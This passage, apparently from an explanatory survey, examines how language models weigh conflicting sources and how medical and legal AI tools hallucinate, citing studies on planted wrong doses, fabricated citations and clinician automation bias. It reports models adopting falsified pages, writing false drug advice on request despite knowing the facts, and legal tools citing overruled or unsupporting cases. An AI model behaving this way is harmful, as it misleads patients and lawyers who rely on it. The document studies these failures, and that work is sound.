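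A model can reasonably infer a drug's class from the ending of its name, but it shouldn't treat that inference as knowledge of the drug. The ending can't show that the drug exists and is little guide to its dose. Mo and colleagues found that models sometimes attributed one drug's properties to another with the same ending. Asking the models to reason in writing made them more cautious about invented drugs but slightly worse at recognizing real ones. A warning prompt might have a similar side effect.

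Some models accept names without any such clue. *Drug or Pokémon?* (Henry, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could spot fabricated medications. According to Mo and colleagues, models mistook the names of Pokémon characters in medication lists for real drugs.

### When a document contradicts the model's memory

An invented disease doesn't conflict with anything the model has learned. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested the harder case, in which a model that can answer correctly on its own is then shown a wrong answer. The models it tested are long out of date, but few later tests are as informative about what makes a model change its answer.

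The researchers wrote 1,294 questions, 249 of them about drug doses, and first asked each model to answer from memory. Then they asked again, this time providing a page that contained an answer. Some versions of the page were correct, while others had been altered, for instance by multiplying a dose by a factor from 0.1 to 10. The first three columns of figures cover questions where the model's memory was right and the page was wrong. The last column covers the reverse.

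| Model | Kept its right answer | Adopted the wrong page | Gave another answer | Adopted the right page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 59% | 31% | 10% | 90% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | 49% | 12% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 61% | 7% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 24% | 63% | 14% | 84% |

GPT-4o adopted what the page said for 90 percent of the right pages and 61 percent of the wrong ones. A model that simply repeated the page would have done so equally often for both, so GPT-4o did distinguish between them, but not well.

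GPT-4o's answers depended partly on how plausible the page's figure was. Asked for the maximum daily dose of the antipsychotic olanzapine for agitation, it answered 20 mg from memory, while the unaltered page gave 30 mg. When the page was changed to 300 mg, the model still answered 20 mg, but when it was changed to 45 mg, the model answered 45 mg. This kind of check would catch a misplaced decimal point but miss a dose one and a half times the correct one.

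The models also deferred to the page more when they were less sure of their own answers. For each rise of 10 percentage points in the probability a model gave its own answer, it was between 1 and 4.5 points less likely to adopt the page's answer, depending on the subject. GPT-4 also followed the page less when told to use reasonable judgment than when told to adhere strictly to the text.

GPT-4o adopted wrong answers 58 percent of the time, but 38 percent when given four more documents. Extra documents can also make a model less likely to use a correct one. With five documents, Claude Opus adopted the right answer 78 percent of the time, down from 90 percent.

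*ClashEval* probably makes the models look more gullible than they were. The dosing pages came from UpToDate, a reference that clinicians rely on, and GPT-4o answered only 58 percent of the dosing questions correctly from memory. By the rule above, a model with that accuracy should follow a reference that is usually right, even though it will then repeat the errors that the researchers planted. The standard prompt also told the models to use the page. They had good reason to doubt the page only when its figure was absurd, and they tended to reject such figures.

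### Does it matter where a claim comes from?

There is some evidence that models, like good readers, also consider who is making a claim. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a 2026 study that gave language models more than a million prompts. Some contained real hospital discharge summaries with one fabricated recommendation added, and others contained health myths from Reddit. Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, reports that the models trusted doctors more than social media.

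That is partly sensible, because discharge summaries are more reliable than Reddit, but anyone can imitate their style. One altered note included advice that patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus drink cold milk, and several models treated this as ordinary medical guidance. Eyal Klang, one of the researchers, concluded that the wording of a claim affected the models' responses more than whether it was correct.

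*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) tested how models respond to web pages that disagree. The researchers asked models controversial yes-or-no questions, supplied a paragraph supporting each answer, and recorded which paragraph the model's answer matched. They ran every pair in both orders because the order can affect the result. The models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored features that people care about, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. When the researchers asked the models whether a paragraph was convincing, the replies were only weakly related to which paragraph the models' answers had matched. A model's explanation of why it trusts a source may therefore not describe what determined its answer.

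Relevance is a poor guide to reliability. A supplement seller's page titled "Does this herb cure arthritis?" matches that question better than a trial report that never uses the word "cure." Software that fetches documents for a model often favors pages like the seller's, because standard systems rank pages only by how similar they are to the question. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes multiplying the similarity by a reliability score, which someone has to choose for each type of source. If the seller's page has a similarity of 0.90 and a reliability of 0.40, it scores 0.36. A trial report with a similarity of 0.75 and a reliability of 0.95 scores 0.71, so it ranks higher.

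Asking a model to judge which documents to trust has shown little benefit so far. In a small experiment, *ConflictScore* (2026) had a model judge how trustworthy its documents were before it rewrote its answers to questions about common misconceptions. The model's score rose from 85.03 to 85.19. The experiment used one mid-sized open model and one test, so a stronger model might gain more.

Source quality should also affect a model's confidence in its answer. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that models given unreliable evidence used it to answer more questions correctly, but their confidence did not properly reflect its unreliability. Irrelevant evidence lowered their confidence on most measures. Under Bayes' rule it should have had no effect, because it is just as likely to turn up whether the answer is right or wrong.

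### Overruled cases and repealed laws

In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) tested whether models can tell from the text of a court decision that it overruled an earlier case. They collected 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision explicitly overruled the earlier one, and gave the models the full text of the later decision, typically about 17,600 words. In the first test, they asked which case or cases the decision overruled. In the second, they named the earlier case and asked whether the decision overruled it. In the third, they asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, which is impossible.

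| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the reversed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro named the overruled cases in 173 of the decisions. When asked directly, it confirmed the overruling in only 100 and answered "unknown" for 131. So it often extracted the fact in one test but did not confirm it from the same text in another. GPT-5 answered "unknown" only three times but wrongly denied the overruling 55 times. A lawyer who trusted such a denial might cite a case that no longer has authority.

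Both models rejected every reversed claim, probably because comparing the two years is enough to reject them. Some errors on the first question were omissions. For example, *Payne v. Tennessee* overruled two earlier cases, and one response named only one. GPT-5 did much better on decisions since 1954 (82 percent) than on those before 1882 (35 percent), though the oldest group had only 17 decisions.

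These tests measure reading more than weighing evidence. Molfetta and colleagues came closer to testing weighing, with 1,127 questions about how one European Union law affects another, for instance by repealing, correcting or extending it. They changed a date, an exception or the relationship between two provisions in the accompanying documents, so that the documents pointed to a wrong answer without stating it. They did the same with medical questions, changing details such as symptoms or test results. Their prompt explicitly allowed the models to discount text that seemed misleading, unlike the standard prompt in *ClashEval*.

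Molfetta and colleagues found that verified sources reliably helped models on medical questions. On legal questions, the models had trouble telling useful citations from misleading ones and were overconfident when the documents were wrong. Larger models were more easily misled, which the researchers link to these models being better at following instructions. The largest open model they tested has 120 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for the strongest current models.

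The difference between law and medicine is less certain, because the medical questions may simply have come with better material. The legal documents were real EU laws, but the medical passages were artificial, and the researchers chose them because they are more helpful than ordinary search results.

### When the user insists

What users say is also evidence. If a pharmacist tells a model that a dose is wrong, the model should take this seriously, because pharmacists are usually right about doses. If the pharmacist then repeats the objection more forcefully without giving a reason, the model has no new evidence and its confidence should not change further.

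*When helpfulness backfires* tested whether models would reject illogical requests about drugs. The drugs came from a list of 550 common ones, each with a brand name and a generic name. For example, it makes no sense to ask for a note advising patients to avoid Tylenol's side effects by switching to acetaminophen, because they are the same drug. The models did not reliably reject such requests, even when they had the knowledge to recognize the error.

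Complying with a request to write a false note differs from believing in an invented disease. The model may still answer correctly if someone asks whether the two drugs are the same, so the note is no sign that it changed its estimate of the facts. A patient who reads the note is misinformed either way, but better information about sources won't help a model that already has the right fact and writes the opposite on request.

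Models also do not always favor the user's view. In the confidence experiments on six open models, average confidence in an answer was lower when it appeared in the user's message than when it appeared in the model's own reply. A model seems more likely to defer to the user when carrying out a request than when judging an answer.

### How this differs from poor calibration

Language models have some mechanism for weighing evidence. GPT-4o rejected an absurd dose, and GPT-5 rejected most invented medical details after a warning. But both seem to have compared the claim with what they had already learned. This works worst on facts the model has never learned, which are also the facts for which a reader most needs a source. To judge those, a model has to rely on where the claim comes from, and there is much weaker evidence that models do this well.

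Poor calibration can make the problem worse. On the dosing questions in *ClashEval*, GPT-4o gave its own answers an average probability of 82 percent, but only 58 percent were right. Suppose there are two possible doses, and a source that is right 75 percent of the time disagrees with the model's answer. Even if the model uses the correct figure for the source and applies Bayes' rule perfectly, it will keep its own answer when it should switch, because it puts its own accuracy at 82 percent instead of 58.

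Conversely, a model can be well calibrated and still respond badly to new evidence, because a probability doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) studies this distinction with coin tosses, adding 8, 16 or 32 new results to a prompt and asking for the next one. If one person has seen 5 heads in 10 tosses and another has seen 50 in 100, both put the chance of heads at 50 percent, and a calibration test at that point can't tell them apart. After another 16 tosses with 12 heads, the first person has seen 65 percent heads overall and the second only 53 percent, so their estimates should now differ.

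Wu and colleagues tried a repair that gives a rough idea of how much each fault contributed. They compared the probability of a model's answer from memory with the probability of its answer after reading the page. Because the two were on different scales, they converted each to a percentile and kept the answer that ranked higher. On questions where either the page or the model's memory was right, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 62 to 75 percent, which removed about a third of its errors, but it became more likely to keep a wrong answer from memory when the page was right.

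The model's own probabilities therefore contained useful information that it had not used in its answers. But the method did not use the page's source, so it could not have helped a model choose between a current label and an outdated one.

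## Does giving the model its sources solve the problem?

Retrieval should help most when a model lacks knowledge. A model that never learned the volume and page of an obscure appeal can copy them from a document, and one that recalls a dose incorrectly can copy it from the drug's label. In tests, retrieval removes most references to nonexistent sources but far fewer of the errors in which a real source doesn't support the claim.

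### How retrieval works and where it fails

A retrieval system first turns the user's question into a search. Many systems convert the question into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search can target the wrong issue. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters product, by asking whether a court should dismiss a wrongful death suit over a plane crash. The answer depends on the law of negligence, but the tool retrieved material about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

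The system then compares the query with its documents and returns the closest matches, which can use similar words but concern a different subject. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine," which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts, it relied on a source that defines "moral turpitude," an unrelated legal term.

Next, the software selects passages for the model to read. A passage may come from the wrong court or concern the wrong statute, and the sentence that shows this may be missing from the excerpt. Lexis+ AI answered a question about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule with a case about deadlines in tax court. Outsiders can't see which text the model received, so they can't tell whether the excerpt was incomplete or the model failed to use part of it. If the passages conflict, the model also has to select which one to follow.

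Finally, the model can misread even the right passage when it writes the answer. In *Robers v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that a bank does not get back part of the money it lost to a fraudulent borrower just by taking over the collateral. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research cited *Robers* for the opposite rule.

Some tools may write the answer first and add citations afterwards. Westlaw's tool repeatedly stated rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it added citations in a second pass and left out any case that Westlaw's records marked as bad law. The outdated rule would then stay in the answer without the citation that could have alerted the lawyer.

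### A test of three legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before running the test, so they couldn't later pick the ones that produced the most errors.

| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Questions from bar exam preparation |
| Specific to a court or period | 70 | Must employers in the Sixth Circuit accommodate a disability that makes commuting hard? |
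| False premise | 22 | Find a case holding that a pedestrian who blocks sunlight from solar panels commits theft |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the opinion in a named case? |

They graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or if it was correct but cited a source that didn't support it. A correct answer with no citation counted only as incomplete, because it made no false claim about a source. Another grader independently checked 48 answers and gave the same verdict on 85 percent of them.

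Lexis+ AI gave accurate, properly supported answers to 65 percent of the questions and hallucinated on 17 percent. Westlaw's tool was accurate on 42 percent and hallucinated on 33 percent. Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on about 17 percent, but it gave incomplete answers to 62 percent, probably because it searches only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers. Excluding incomplete answers, about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's answers contained a hallucination, as did over 40 percent of those from each of the other two tools.

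These rates apply to whole answers, so a single misgrounded citation was enough to fail an otherwise good answer. This put Westlaw's tool at a disadvantage because it gave longer answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. The researchers also counted a citation to an overruled case as misgrounded, although a lawyer might still find the case a useful starting point.

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without retrieval. They handled false premises fairly well, so agreeing with a mistaken user explains few of their errors. Magesh and colleagues compared the retrieved documents with the answers to find likely causes, and some answers had more than one:

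| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor search results | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source that doesn't apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with a mistaken user | 6% | 0% | 3% |

A better search would help Lexis+ AI most. Westlaw's tool often found relevant documents but drew the wrong conclusion from them, and missing knowledge is unlikely to explain those errors.

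### The vendors' objections and newer tests

The first version of the study, from May 2024, did not test Westlaw's main research tool. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) pointed out that the study quoted a Thomson Reuters executive, Mike Dahn, as saying that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero," but that Dahn was talking about that tool. Thomson Reuters told Artificial Lawyer that researchers should use a product for its intended purpose (*Stanford GenAI Study Debacle*, 2024).

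That objection was fair, and the researchers then tested the tool Dahn had meant. It hallucinated about twice as often as the first one. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024), Dahn replied that internal tests showed about 90 percent accuracy "based on how our customers use it." Both figures could be right, because Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions and did not try to estimate the error rate in everyday use. Only the vendors know what their customers ask. But even 90 percent accuracy means that one answer in ten is inaccurate, which is more than "nearly zero."

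LexisNexis presented the study as a win over Thomson Reuters in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, although its own tool hallucinated on about one question in six.

The tests ran between March and May 2024, so the products tested are now old. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* notes that they predate Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August.

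Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested newer Westlaw and Lexis features that survey the law of all 50 states. They used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, with answers from a compilation by US Department of Labor attorneys. Westlaw's tool got 58 percent right and Lexis's got 64 percent, compared with 50 percent for answering "yes" every time.

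The two tools failed in opposite ways. Westlaw's tool found 91 percent of the laws it should have found but also reported 596 that weren't in the compilation. For example, it wrongly reported that Alaska can deduct food stamp debts from unemployment payments, and pointed to unrelated sections of the code. Lexis's tool made 97 such errors but found only 29 percent of the laws. A lawyer who checked every citation would catch Westlaw's false reports more easily than Lexis's omissions, since an omitted law leaves no citation to check.

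A third tool, STARA, which some of the same researchers had helped develop, got 83 percent right. It records where each provision sits in the legal code and adds the definitions and cross-references needed to understand it. The researchers found that many of STARA's apparent errors were real laws that the government attorneys had missed, such as self-employment programs in five states. Correcting for this raised its score to 92 percent, but they didn't make the same correction for the commercial tools, so 83 percent is the fair figure to compare with theirs. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters of input, so the researchers had to shorten the background they gave it. Even so, the gap suggests that preparing the documents better can prevent many errors.

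Neither commercial tool in this test is a general research assistant. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) did test general research, with 200 US legal questions. According to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), three specialized products and ChatGPT scored within four points of one another and at least as well as the lawyers. But Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that none of the market leaders took part, so the result doesn't show whether Westlaw and Lexis have improved.

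Lawyers and litigants still have problems with these products. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

### HalluHard: checking claims against their sources

The broadest test of newer models with and without web search is *HALLUHARD* (2026), by Fan, Delsad and colleagues. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on law, medical guidelines and research papers and 200 on coding. *Hallucination-Free?* supplied most of the legal questions. Another language model writes two follow-up questions, each based on the previous reply, so every conversation has three turns. The tested models must cite a source for each factual claim.

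An automated judge then extracts individual claims from the replies. It searches for each cited source, opens the full text, including PDFs, and checks whether the source exists and supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. To limit costs, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each subject except coding and checked up to five claims per reply. For coding, the judge looked for nonexistent software packages and functions and passed or failed the whole reply.

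| Model | Law | Medicine | Research | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 15.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate and helped most in medicine and research. In law, it helped Opus 4.5 less and didn't help GPT-5.2. It can also introduce errors, as it did when GPT-4o checked drug lists that contained no interactions.

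A true statement fails if its reference has the wrong year or if the source supports only part of it, and a model without search has to produce the reference from memory. The medical figures therefore don't mean that 86 percent of Opus 4.5's medical statements were false. The questions cover subjects such as how a class of cancer drugs works, so the figures also don't show how often models get doses wrong.

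The legal figures are also not directly comparable with those in *Hallucination-Free?*. Opus 4.5 with search fails on 33 percent of claims, while Westlaw's tool fails on 33 percent of answers. If a third of claims fail independently of one another, an answer with five claims has an 87 percent chance of containing at least one failure.

For the questions about research papers, Fan and colleagues reported the two kinds of failure separately:

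| Model | Reference wrong or nonexistent | Claim not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

With search, most of the models' references were real and correct, but their text often claimed more than the sources supported. This was partly because many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from search results, so they may have filled in details from a summary.

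The judge makes mistakes too. On roughly 120 claims about research papers, it agreed with two human readers 97 percent of the time on whether the reference was right and 88 percent of the time on whether the source supported the claim. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the drop from 84 to 30 percent is far too large to be explained by the judge's errors.

Hallucination rates rose in later turns on every subject except coding. Fan and colleagues think models build on their own earlier mistakes, which remain in the conversation. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn references in later turns, and Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of its 256. Copied references seem too rare to account for the whole rise, and follow-up questions may also be harder. In coding, where the rate fell, follow-up questions tended to narrow to one function or bug.

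In a separate test without long answers, the researchers asked models about obscure artworks and papers and about invented ones. The models were more likely to guess than abstain when the work was real but obscure, compared with when it was invented, perhaps because they had learned the names of real works but not the details. This fits the finding that a familiar name can suppress Claude's tendency to decline to answer. It also suggests that a system shouldn't leave the model to decide when to search, because a model that only partly recognizes a case may not look it up.

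Both models in the tables date from late 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. In the test, newer and larger models generally did better, so current models would probably have lower rates.

### Looking up cases and comparing quotations

Software can also check an answer after the model has written it. The simplest check looks up each citation in a case database and compares the names. In a test for *Who Checks the Citations?*, a model cited *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* at 995 F.2d 348. A lookup catches this at once, because the case at that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

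The same lookup would have passed a citation to *Blackwell v. Eskin* in a 2025 brief. The case is real and the citation numbers are right, but the lawyer cited it for a rule about identifying defamatory statements, and the opinion contains no such rule.

A lookup also depends on its database, which may lack a real decision, making it look invented, or may contain fakes. When Judge Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his order in *Mata*, Westlaw and Lexis both imported its full text and linked its citations, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). They replaced the text with an image within days. Both services have also occasionally linked a fake case name to the real case with the same citation, so a working link doesn't prove that the named case exists.

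Comparing a quotation with its source word for word immediately catches changed wording. For example, *Who Checks the Citations?* altered a brief by changing a dispute that "falls within those carve-outs" to one that "resides within those exclusions."

A model that is given the right source can still attribute a statement in it to the wrong party. Westlaw's tool wrote that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognized players' "full intellectual property protection" for things they created in the online game Second Life. Those words are in the opinion, but the court was describing an announcement by the defendant.

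Catching errors like this requires reading the case. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested models on 1,300 excerpts. Most came from real appeal briefs filed before 2022, half of which they altered to include errors. Their best system, GPT-5 with access to legal searches, caught 84 percent of the errors overall and 83 percent of the misrepresented cases. It caught only 53 percent of the wrong page numbers, partly because page numbers are hard to get without a commercial subscription. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) also found that models accepted citations to the right case at the wrong page.

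The system also raised many false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught (recall, *R*) with the share of warnings that are right (precision, *P*), was 55 percent. Solving for precision gives

$$P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1} = \frac{0.55 \times 0.844}{2 \times 0.844 - 0.55} \approx 0.41$$

So about six in ten warnings were wrong. A carefully written brief would contain far fewer errors than the test did, which means an even larger share of the warnings would be false. A lawyer might soon start to ignore them. Still, the system found several genuine citation errors in briefs that lawyers had submitted to state supreme courts before chatbots were available.

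A citation can pass all these checks even when the rule it is cited for has been overturned. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that an authority must support the claim in the relevant court, on the relevant date and at that stage of the case. Lexis+ AI described the rule in a California case, *Arturo D.*, as current law and cited *People v. Lopez*, which had overturned it. Both cases exist, and *Lopez* discusses *Arturo D.*, so a lookup does not reveal the error. Catching it requires a record of which decisions overruled which.

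### Taking the dose from a database

For drug doses, the model can identify the drug, route, age and weight, and a program can look up the dose per kilogram and do the multiplication. In the earlier example of the 14 kg child, the program would catch the error if the model wrote 350 mg instead of 210 mg because it used the wrong dose per kilogram.

It would miss an error in the weight. Suppose a nurse weighs the child in pounds and enters 31 as kilograms:

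$$15\ \text{mg/kg} \times 31\ \text{kg} = 465\ \text{mg}$$

This is more than twice the correct dose. The daily limit doesn't catch the error either, because the program calculates the limit from the same wrong weight. Four doses come to 1,860 mg, which is below the limit of 75 × 31 = 2,325 mg. A rule that compares the weight with the child's age might flag the error. The program would also miss a dose of acetaminophen syrup that a parent gave at home and nobody recorded.

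Having a program apply dose limits should be safer than putting them in the model's prompt. In the painkiller study by Kousar and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini approved more prohibited doses when given the label facts than without them. A program with a single-dose limit of 1,000 mg will reject 2,000 mg every time, provided the model passes it the right drug and amount.

The benefit of giving a model its sources depends on how many of its errors come from wrong facts. In the British evaluation of medication reviews, wrong facts caused only a small share of the failures. Most of the others were failures to apply the facts correctly to the patient, which looking up the facts doesn't fix.

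### Legal work graded all or nothing

A law firm can also give a model all the documents it needs, so that it doesn't have to search for law. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks of this kind from Harvey, a company that makes AI products for lawyers. In one, the model gets a folder of contracts and other files from an invented $458 million acquisition. It has to find every clause that a change of ownership would trigger and write a memo for the board.

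The grading rules for that memo list 57 criteria, covering facts, financial exposure and recommended actions. If the memo fails one, it gets no credit. A hallucination about a listed point, such as a false statement about whether a license remains exclusive after the sale, is therefore enough to fail the task. But so is omitting a listed point, and a false statement that no criterion covers may not affect the grade, so the failure rate doesn't measure how often the model hallucinates.

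Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) tested models on 120 unpublished tasks with internet access turned off. As of November 19, 2026, the best model, Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3 percent of the criteria but completed only 27 percent of the tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6 percent and completed 16 percent. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reported in July that the best model completed 14 percent and that 13 of 28 models completed none. The two sets of scores are not comparable because the setups differed.

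The gap between the two scores is mostly due to the number of criteria per task, which is about 60 in the full benchmark. If a model had an independent 96.3 percent chance of meeting each criterion, it would meet all of them in 0.963<sup>60</sup>, or about 10 percent, of the tasks. Gemini 4 Argon did better than that, which suggests that its failures cluster in certain tasks. At the same rate, an average piece of work would fail about two of its 60 criteria, and the lawyer reviewing it would have to find those failures without the grading list.

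## Do professional checks and court rules catch the errors?

Courts and hospitals rely on people to catch a model's remaining errors, so the protection for clients and patients depends on the share of errors reviewers notice. In experiments, people noticed fewer errors when they trusted the tool, and a confident tone raised their trust whether or not the answer was right.

### The arithmetic of checking

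Suppose a law firm's model produces 1,000 citations, 2 percent of them false, and a reviewer catches 90 percent of the false ones. The number left is

$$1{,}000 \times 0.02 \times (1 - 0.90) = 2$$

The table shows what happens if the reviewer comes to trust the model and catches fewer errors. The last column assumes that errors are independent.

| Share caught | False citations caught | False citations left | Chance that a brief with 20 citations contains one |
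|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | 2 | 4% |
| 70% | 14 | 6 | 11% |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 18% |
| 20% | 4 | 16 | 28% |

A better model can leave more errors in the finished work if its reviewer becomes less careful. If the model's false citations fall from 20 to 10 in 1,000, but the reviewer catches only 60 percent of them instead of 90 percent, four remain instead of two. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this kind of effect the accuracy paradox. They argue that the more authoritative a system seems, the less people question it.

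Checking 1,000 citations at five minutes each takes 83 hours, or about 4.6 hours for each false one caught. If only two in 1,000 were false, each catch would take about 46 hours. Five minutes is enough to look up a case but rarely enough to read it, so catching misgrounded citations would take much longer.

### How wording changes trust

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether readers can tell right answers from wrong ones by their text. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answers, and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be right. The participants could not see the model's own probabilities.

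When readers saw the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than chance. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same task. Readers therefore missed much of what those probabilities showed about the models' errors.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin with "I am not sure," "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure," and varied the length of the explanation. Readers trusted more confident versions and longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them spot errors. The readers' AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a statement of confidence.

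Readers were better at judging whether answers were correct when the confidence of the wording matched the model's own probability for the answer. The researchers estimated this by keeping only the responses that already matched, so they didn't test a finished product. Most participants also knew little about the subjects. On multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33 percent of the time and the model was right 39 percent of the time. A pharmacist or lawyer should do better, especially with a reference book.

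*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared how an AI system's certainty and its correctness affected people's confidence in their own decisions. That confidence averaged about 5.9 on a seven-point scale when the system was highly certain and 5.6 when it was not. Partial eta squared, the share of variation an effect explains after the other measured effects are removed, was 0.12 for certainty and only 0.03 for whether the advice was correct.

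General warnings seem to lower trust in good and bad answers alike. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that telling people about the risks reduced their trust in models for health information, but not their confidence that they knew when to rely on one. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedged wording made people accept fewer answers without making their decisions more accurate. It also cites an experiment in which people's acceptance depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the system's stated confidence.

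More detailed displays of uncertainty can backfire. In the experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), showing uncertainty for individual tokens made people agree with the model more often. Showing it for relations within the answer made them click fewer links and run fewer web searches, perhaps because they treated the display as a substitute for checking. Citations can also raise trust even when the source gives weak support, according to evidence cited in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), so readers are especially likely to miss a misgrounded citation.

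### Doctors given wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite contrary information. Psychologists first described it in aviation, long before chatbots. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes the bias worse, but found no study that had tested this directly in clinicians.

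In the review's clearest estimate of the bias, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82 to 46 percent. An error rate of 12 in 40 is high, and each suggestion was a category on a standard scale, with no persuasive prose.

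*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan that randomly divided 44 doctors into two groups. Both groups diagnosed six invented patients and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. One group got error-free recommendations, while the researchers inserted errors into three of the other group's six. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically.

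The group with error-free advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning. The group with errors in half of its recommendations scored 73.3 percent, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The drop was presumably larger on the cases with errors. The advice was optional, but about 70 percent of the participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group that worked without advice. It therefore shows how much planted errors hurt, but not whether doctors with an imperfect model do worse than doctors working alone.

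A warning about a particular answer can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the average judgment of three other models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so it can't show which helped. The ratings would miss an error that all three models shared.

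*A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomized trial of Google's medical system AMIE, found that cardiologists overseeing the system usually identified its clinically significant hallucinations, which general cardiologists reported in 6.5 percent of responses. The cardiologists often described the hallucinations as mild, such as assuming the patient's sex. One response mentioned a feature of a heart scan that the scan report did not explicitly state. These results for natural errors are more reassuring than those for planted errors, but catching mild errors is weak evidence that a tired doctor would notice a doubled dose.

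### A model working alongside pharmacists

People often cite the hospital study *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that pharmacists can work safely with a model. Six pharmacists in Singapore reviewed invented but realistic prescriptions in 40 cases from 16 specialties. The cases contained 91 prescribing errors, adapted from the hospital's records of mistakes and interventions. Each pharmacist reviewed some cases alone and others with a written review by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

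Reviewers got credit only if they identified the drug and the problem and recommended a suitable remedy. The pharmacists' figure for serious errors is an approximation derived from the improvement that Ong and colleagues report.

| Reviewer | All errors found | Serious errors found | Reported problems that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
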